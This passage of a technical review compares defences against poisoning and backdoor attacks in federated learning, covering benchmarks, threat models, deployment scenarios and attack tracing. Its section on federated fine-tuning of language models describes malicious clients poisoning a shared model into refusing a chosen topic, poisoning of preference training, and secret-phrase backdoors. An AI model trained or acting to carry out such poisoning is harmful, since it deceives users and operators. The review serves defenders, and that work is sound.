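In a real system, the server often has to combine scores that clients compute themselves. Bermbach and Zirpins (2026) warn that averaging these scores, weighted by each client's number of examples, doesn't always give the same result as a central test. It does for accuracy, but not for precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct. Suppose two hospitals each test 100 scans. One flags a single scan, correctly, and the other flags 99, 33 of them correctly. Their precisions are 100% and 33%, which average 67%, but the precision across all 100 flagged scans is only 34%. Clients should therefore report how many cases they flagged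 and how many of those were correct, so that the server can calculate the overall precision. Dishonest clients can report false counts, so a research comparison should use a central test set or the honest clients' data.

### Time and memory

Ratios of computing time are hard to interpret without the underlying figures. In Zhang and colleagues' test, FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long as plain averaging. In *BackFed*, FoolsGold took 0.58 seconds to combine a round's updates and plain averaging took 0.35 seconds, a ratio of 1.7. Both tests used small networks, so differences in the code and in what each group timed probably explain much of the gap between the two ratios. A useful report gives seconds per round, the hardware, the number of clients and the size of the model, and separates the server's work from the clients'.

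Memory limits can also rule out a defence. An update for a ResNet-18 takes about 47 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. A server that takes a plain average can add each update to a running total and then delete the update. A straightforward Krum program keeps all the updates until it has compared them, which takes 2.3 gigabytes with 50 clients.

### Keep a record of every run

Someone who doubts a result needs to find the run that produced it. *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* saves each run's full configuration, code version and computer system details and, for some datasets, a fingerprint of the list that describes the data files. It also states that the fingerprint doesn't cover the contents of the clients' files, and that the version number doesn't reveal code changes that nobody saved as a new version. A fingerprint of the data files and a copy of the modified code would fill these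 gaps.

The record should include failed runs. *FedHisto-PAST* (2026), an attack-free study of lung tissue images, planned five seeds for each of five methods. One run ended with an error because its recorded history didn't match the number of completed rounds. The study reports that method's average over the other four seeds, explains why, and doesn't estimate the missing score.

It is right to exclude a run that failed because of an accident unrelated to the method. If the defence itself makes training collapse, however, the low accuracy is a valid result. Leaving it out would overstate the performance of a defence that works only when training goes well.

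Reproducing a known result is also a good way to test the code. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* compares its plain-averaging results with the published averages for the same medical datasets. No attack or defence is involved at that stage, so a mismatch would point to a fault in the setup.

### Which software to use

Four open-source programs cover different parts of this procedure. *ByzFL* (2025) is a library for building experiments, while the other three come with a standard setup.

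| Software | What it can test | What its standard setup fixes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLPoison (Zhang and colleagues) | 15 attacks and 17 defences, with FedSGD, FedAvg or FedOpt | Every client takes part; IID data or a Dirichlet α of 0.5 | Published results cover only images and give no spread |
| *BackFed* | 14 attacks and 17 defences, on images and text | Random sampling; 10% malicious clients; no clean data at the server | Only backdoors |
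| TFLlib (Chen and colleagues) | Backdoor and untargeted attacks on images, text and tables, with slow devices and lost updates | 100 clients, ten per round; plain averaging | Published results cover only backdoors and no defences |
| *ByzFL* | Robust aggregation rules and configurable attacks, with several data splits and training procedures | Nothing; the user describes the experiment in one configuration file | Two users' results are comparable only if their files match |

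FLPoison is the most convenient choice for testing one defence against both untargeted attacks and backdoors. BackFed suits backdoor tests with realistic sampling, and some of its datasets keep each writer's or user's data together, so they don't need an artificial split. BackFed reports a running time less than a seventh of FLPoison's with 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10. It can also stop waiting for clients that take too long, so it can be used to test whether a slow attack would miss the server's deadline.

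TFLlib simulates devices and connections, which is useful for a phone system, but the experimenter would have to add the defences. Using any one of these programs doesn't guarantee equal tuning budgets, so the experimenter should check those too.

### What cannot be made equal

Some defences need resources that others can't use. *BackFed* rules out clean data at the server because collecting it conflicts with the purpose of federated learning, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave FLTrust data that matched the clients'. Neither choice helps an operator who has 200 clean images that don't quite match the clients' data.

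Defences that use clean data should have their own table, along with a simple baseline that uses the same data. For the baseline, the server could train on its clean examples and include the resulting update in the plain average, as if it came from one more honest client. The experimenter can then repeat the comparison with 100 clean examples, with 1,000, and with 1,000 that lack one class. If FLTrust beats the median only with 1,000 examples that cover every class, an operator can decide whether collecting them is worthwhile.

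The experimenter can handle a limit on the number of attackers similarly, by running the defence with the correct number, half that number and twice that number, and reporting all three results.

Other requirements are either met or not. FLDetector needs regular updates from the same clients, which a phone system can't provide, and most robust aggregation rules can't run on updates hidden by secure aggregation. A defence that can't run in the system being tested should be marked "not applicable", with the reason. Readers could take a score of zero to mean that it ran and failed, or take a score from a different system to mean that it can run in this one.

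## Which defence suits which scenario?

An operator can rule out many defences before comparing scores, because the system can't run them or because they guard against attackers it is unlikely to face. As a starting point, a table by Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues matches their ten groups of defences to five classes of attack: untargeted poisoning, targeted poisoning, property inference, membership inference and feature inference.

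### Groups of defences against classes of attack

Each of the table's 50 pairings has one of four grades. A complete defence stops the attacks, a partial one significantly reduces their effect, and "no defence" means the effect hardly changes. "Unknown" covers pairings with too few experiments and too little theory to judge.

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues conclude that methods based on differential privacy also give partial protection against poisoning, but defences against poisoning don't protect privacy. They found no complete defence against property inference.

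The table credits a group of defences if at least one of them works. This limits its value as advice, because an operator who picks a rule from a well-graded group may choose one that fails. For example, the median and the trimmed mean both belong to robust aggregation, but when five attackers sent random parameters in the survey's own tests, the median worked and the trimmed mean failed.

A group's grades in different columns can also come from different members. Server-side differential privacy includes the weak version, which stopped most backdoors in the survey but adds too little noise to guarantee privacy, so the group's grades for backdoors and privacy may not apply to the same setting. The grades also don't account for the type of system. Robust aggregation gets the same grade whether the server sees every update or only their sum, although most of its rules can't run when the server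 sees only the sum.

### What large production systems need

Shejwalkar and colleagues start from the attacker instead. They define eight threat models by what the attacker can alter, whether it sees the global model, and whether it adapts during training. They consider only two practical. In one, the attacker corrupts the data on some devices once, before training, without seeing the model. In the other, it breaks into devices, sees the global model whenever the server selects one of those devices, and adapts its updates.

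Their limits for these attackers, 0.1% and 0.01% of clients, come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from observed attacks. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs such a system. The costs they describe make the limits plausible. At about $25 per phone, an attacker would pay $2.5 million for 0.01% of Gboard's billion installations and $6.25 billion for a quarter of them. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Using the same access to steal passwords would probably make more money.

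They tested untargeted attacks on handwritten characters, photographs and shopping records. With a plain average, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Clients | Sampled per round | No attack | False data, 0.1% of clients | False updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

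Elsewhere in the paper, the FEMNIST losses are about 5 points for false data and 2 for false updates, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The last CIFAR-10 figure can't come from corrupting a fixed 0.01% of the 1,000 clients, because that would be a tenth of a client.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even the plain average is highly robust in practice. But they score each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, and they also report that one enormous false update stops a plain average from learning anything further. On FEMNIST, with 50 clients per round for 500 rounds, the chance that the server selects at least one attacker is

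$$1 - 0.9999^{50 \times 500} \approx 92\%$$

Most runs would therefore end with a ruined model, while the score is taken from the best model before the collapse. An operator who keeps earlier copies could restore one, but this is a poor reason to leave the average unprotected.

Their case for a simple defence is much stronger. With a limit on the length of each update, attacks at the practical shares of malicious clients reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point on all three datasets. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did no better. In a longer test, with 5,000 rounds and 0.1% of clients sending false updates, accuracy fell by less than 5 points under the length limit and did not fall under the other two rules. But a production system may sample 5,000 clients per round. Multi-Krum would then have to compare 12.5 million pairs of updates, whereas the limit only requires calculating one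 length per client.

Capping the number of examples each client may use also works against false data, because the attacks grow stronger with more mislabelled examples. However, with up to 1% of clients corrupt, the attacks had a negligible effect on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 even when each attacker used 1,000 times as many examples as an average client.

Later work, including Khan and colleagues' test on Stack Overflow posts, mostly supports these conclusions for untargeted attacks on large systems. The conclusions don't extend to backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues left out of their tests. They note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, even though it has no effect as an untargeted attack on an undefended system.

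### Millions of phones under secure aggregation

The most likely attacker here is someone who feeds false data to some phones, or who has modified the app on a much smaller number. Most of the robust aggregation rules can't be used in their usual form with secure aggregation, and phones take part too rarely for FLDetector or FedRecover to work.

A length limit and a cap on examples are still possible, but their protection depends on who enforces them. If the app shortens its own update before masking it, the limit applies to honest phones and phones with false data, but a modified app can skip this step. The operator then needs either a proof of length from each phone, which is practical only for small models, or protected server hardware that checks the updates. Google's newest Gboard system runs the training in such hardware, which leaves only false data, the weaker of the two practical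 threat models.

An attacker can do little if the server enforces a limit on the length of each update. If the server samples 5,000 phones and 0.01% of all phones are malicious, a false update arrives in about two rounds out of five and can move the average by at most 1/5,000 of the limit. Client-level differential privacy suits this setup because it already requires a length limit, although its formal guarantee against poisoning covers only a few attackers, not 100,000 phones.

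Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the model in training is separate from the one in use on phones. The operator can therefore test each new version before release and keep the old one if accuracy has fallen.

The evidence that this combination works is fairly strong for untargeted attacks, although nobody has measured how many phones real attackers control. It is weaker for backdoors, because limiting the length of updates doesn't stop persistent attacks aimed at rare inputs. A large phone system is safer mainly because attackers seldom take part in enough training rounds.

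### Ten hospitals with very different patients

A hospital has little reason to sabotage a model that its own doctors will use. False updates are more likely to come from mislabelled records, faulty software or an intruder. A partner or coordinator who is curious about other hospitals' patients may be a more likely threat than any of these. The choice of defence should therefore give privacy at least as much weight as protection against poisoning.

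Shejwalkar and colleagues found that false data did no harm in cross-silo systems, but their attackers were individual customers or patients. The attackers spread false records over many organisations or concentrated them in a few, and the honest organisations outweighed them. This result is weak evidence about a system where one of ten hospitals is corrupt, because that hospital supplies a tenth of the updates in every round.

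Ten clients are enough to run most robust aggregation rules. Krum's condition allows up to three attackers and Bulyan's allows one. However, these rules can discard a specialised hospital's contribution because its patients differ from those at other hospitals. Ten clients are also too few for client-level differential privacy.

A reasonable choice is to limit the length of each update and average the updates using weights that the hospitals fix by contract, so that none can gain influence by overstating its number of patients. The limit slows an attacker but doesn't stop one. If honest updates didn't pull the model back, a hospital that pushed in the same direction for 100 rounds could move it by ten times the limit.

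Unlike a phone, a hospital can inspect its own records for wrong labels before training, which Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider feasible for large organisations. It can also test every new version of the shared model on its own patients' data, and keep a personal model in case the shared one gets worse.

If accuracy falls, the coordinator can compute ten averages, each leaving out one hospital, and ask all ten hospitals to test each one. Leaving out a saboteur should improve accuracy at most of the others. Leaving out the hospital with rare diseases should mainly lower accuracy for its own patients. These 100 tests won't find a backdoor, and a dishonest hospital can misreport its results. Anyone who has the full average and an average without one hospital can also calculate that hospital's update.

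The hospitals must therefore decide whether to trust someone with their individual updates. If they do, that party can run the tests above. Otherwise, they can use secure aggregation and rely on local tests and personal models. Either way, they should consider differential privacy for each patient, because membership attacks have worked well on hospital records, although the noise may greatly reduce accuracy. The evidence for this scenario is weak because most experiments use 30 or more clients with artificially divided images, so a consortium should run its own trial with simulated attackers before relying on any rule.

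### A server that holds clean data

Some operators have suitable data of their own, as a camera maker may if it owns labelled photographs that resemble its customers'. The main danger is an attacker who registers many fake clients, which could outnumber the honest ones, so the median, Krum and every other rule that needs an honest majority are unsuitable.

FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, and it performed best in FLPoison's tests against model poisoning. It is the best-supported choice against untargeted attacks, provided the server sees individual updates and has data that cover everything the clients' data do. It is less convincing against backdoors. Multi-Krum did much better against them on CIFAR-10, so an operator might filter the updates with Multi-Krum before applying FLTrust. But the filter would require an honest majority, and neither benchmark tested the combination.

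The operator should keep part of the clean data for testing, because examples used to guide the training can't also test it independently. With 1,000 images, it could use 500 for each purpose. An accuracy of 80% measured on 500 images has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a test of this size would miss a small untargeted attack. It would also miss most backdoors, since clean images don't contain the trigger.

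The evidence is good for clean data that match the clients' and much thinner for data that don't.

### Fine-tuning a language model together

In federated instruction tuning, clients adapt a shared language model using their own instructions and answers. An attacker may want to change the model's behaviour on one subject without making it worse in general. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes malicious clients that train on refusals to discuss a chosen topic until the shared model also refuses to discuss it. A company could use this attack to stop an assistant from answering questions about a rival's products.

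The study varied the share of malicious clients from 1% to 20%, using both false data and altered updates. Refusals rose as the share increased. At 20%, helpfulness and safety also tended to fall, because fewer clients supplied ordinary instructions and safety examples.

Other clients do harm without meaning to. *FedDetox* (2026) deals with clients who don't know that their data contain toxic text. It cleans the data on each device, where large safety filters such as Llama Guard would need too much memory. The method suits careless clients, but a malicious client can skip the cleaning. *FedDetox* also cites research in which robust aggregation failed to stop malicious clients from weakening a model's safety training. It cites another study in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices between answers. If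 all clients held equal amounts of data, one fully corrupt client in 200 would supply that share.

Rules that compare distances between updates are a poor fit because honest clients write about different subjects, so their updates differ anyway, and a client that teaches refusals can send an update of ordinary length. Low-rank adaptation adds another difficulty because each client sends two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and only their product changes the model. For example, if each matrix has a single entry, a client with $B = 1$ and $A = 3$ makes the same change as one with $B = 3$ and $A = 1$, since both products are 3. But averaging the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately gives 2 and 2, whose product is 4. A server that compares or averages the two matrices separately can therefore misjudge what a client has contributed.

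*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that existing defences are often unstable on large language-model updates and have difficulty detecting fine-grained malicious behaviour. Its own defence probes the changes in clients' parameters for signs of malicious training. This kind of check usually needs access to individual updates, so secure aggregation would rule it out.

The operator's most dependable step is to test the combined model before release. A safety test that counts every refusal as a success would give a better score to a model poisoned to refuse harmless questions. The test should therefore include harmless questions on many topics and compare the model's refusals with those of the original model. If the original refused 2 of 100 harmless questions about a subject and the combined model refuses 40, the operator should investigate. Such a test can find a topic that the attacker has blocked,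 but it will probably miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* notes that research on federated alignment usually relies on clients to supply the safety training. A server with its own examples could repeat that training after the last round, so that malicious clients couldn't dilute it. The repeated training would also have to include helpful answers, because safety examples alone might reinforce the unwanted refusals.

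A sensible arrangement is to admit only known clients, clean data on honest devices, and have the server test and retrain the resulting model. There is direct evidence that the attacks work but little that the defences do. Neither FLPoison nor BackFed shows which defence would stop topic-specific refusals.

### What the platforms offer

An operator also depends on what its software provides. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms and simulators. These are the eight they describe as frameworks for real deployment:

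| Platform | Organisation | Differential privacy | Secure aggregation | Rules against poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATE | WeBank | No | Yes | None |
| IBM FL | IBM | Yes | Yes | Krum |
| MindsporeFL | Huawei | Yes | Yes | None |
| PySyft | OpenMined | Yes | No | None |
| FedLearner | ByteDance | No | No | None |
| FedScope | Alibaba | Yes | No | Bulyan, Krum and others |
| PaddleFL | Baidu | Yes | Yes | None |
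| FedML | University of Southern California | Yes | Yes | None |

The three platforms without secure aggregation have other ways to hide updates. All three offer homomorphic encryption, and two also offer secure multi-party computation. Among the six simulators, only Flower has rules against poisoning, and these are again Bulyan and Krum.

Krum is thus the most widely available robust rule, although it suits few of the scenarios above. When Shejwalkar and colleagues compared defences without attackers, on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 1,000 clients, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy, while the plain average and the length limit both reached 86.6%. Length limits aren't on the list, but a server that applies central differential privacy has to shorten long updates. An operator may be able to use that part of the software without adding the noise.

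The list describes software packages, which may differ from the systems companies run themselves. The list's only Google entry is TensorFlow Federated, a simulator listed with differential privacy alone, but Google has used secure aggregation in production. Features also change between releases, so an operator should check the current documentation before rejecting a platform because the list omits a feature.

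Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of robust rules to their complexity and to the computation and extra infrastructure they need. Shejwalkar and colleagues' results suggest another reason, that large phone systems may not need such rules. A small consortium may still need protection that its platform doesn't include.

### Tracing an attack afterwards

Every defence can fail, and the operator then has to find out which clients were responsible. FLForensics is a method for this purpose that starts from an input the released model gets wrong. One way to score the clients is to estimate how far each one's stored updates pushed the model towards that wrong answer:

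$$c_k = \sum_t p_k\,\langle \nabla \ell(w_t; x, y'),\ \Delta_k^t \rangle$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y'$ is the wrong label, $p_k$ is client $k$'s weight in the average and $\Delta_k^t$ is its update in round $t$. A strongly negative score means the client made the wrong label more likely. Suppose the gradient is (−2, 1) and each client has a weight of 0.1. An update of (0.5, −0.2) scores −0.12, while an update of (0.1, 0.2) scores zero.

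A client with a low score may still be honest. If the wrong label is "bird", for example, honest clients with many bird pictures may also push the model towards that label. The investigator therefore has to compare the scores with those for an ordinary picture of a bird and look for clients that stand out only on the suspicious input.

Tracing suits hospitals and banks best. The server can store updates from ten clients, and a contract can set out what happens to one that cheated. In a phone system, secure aggregation may hide individual updates from the server, and banning a few phones achieves little if the attacker can buy more. Later checks are still possible with secure aggregation. Each client could sign a commitment to its hidden update, and the contract could require it to reveal that update to an auditor after an incident.

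*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey focused on accountability, examines what evidence an investigation needs to establish who acted, what changed and when, and whether someone else can verify the record. It also considers a dishonest server, which can change the clients' weights, send different clients different models, or help a client plant a backdoor. A log that only the server keeps is poor evidence against the server's operator. In a consortium, each member could keep signed copies of the global models, the weights and the commitments.

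According to the survey, tools for verifying a server's work are still limited, and few systems combine privacy, robustness and accountability. Audits also come too late to protect anyone the model has already harmed. But they can deter a known partner, and they give the operator grounds to exclude a client and retrain the model without it.
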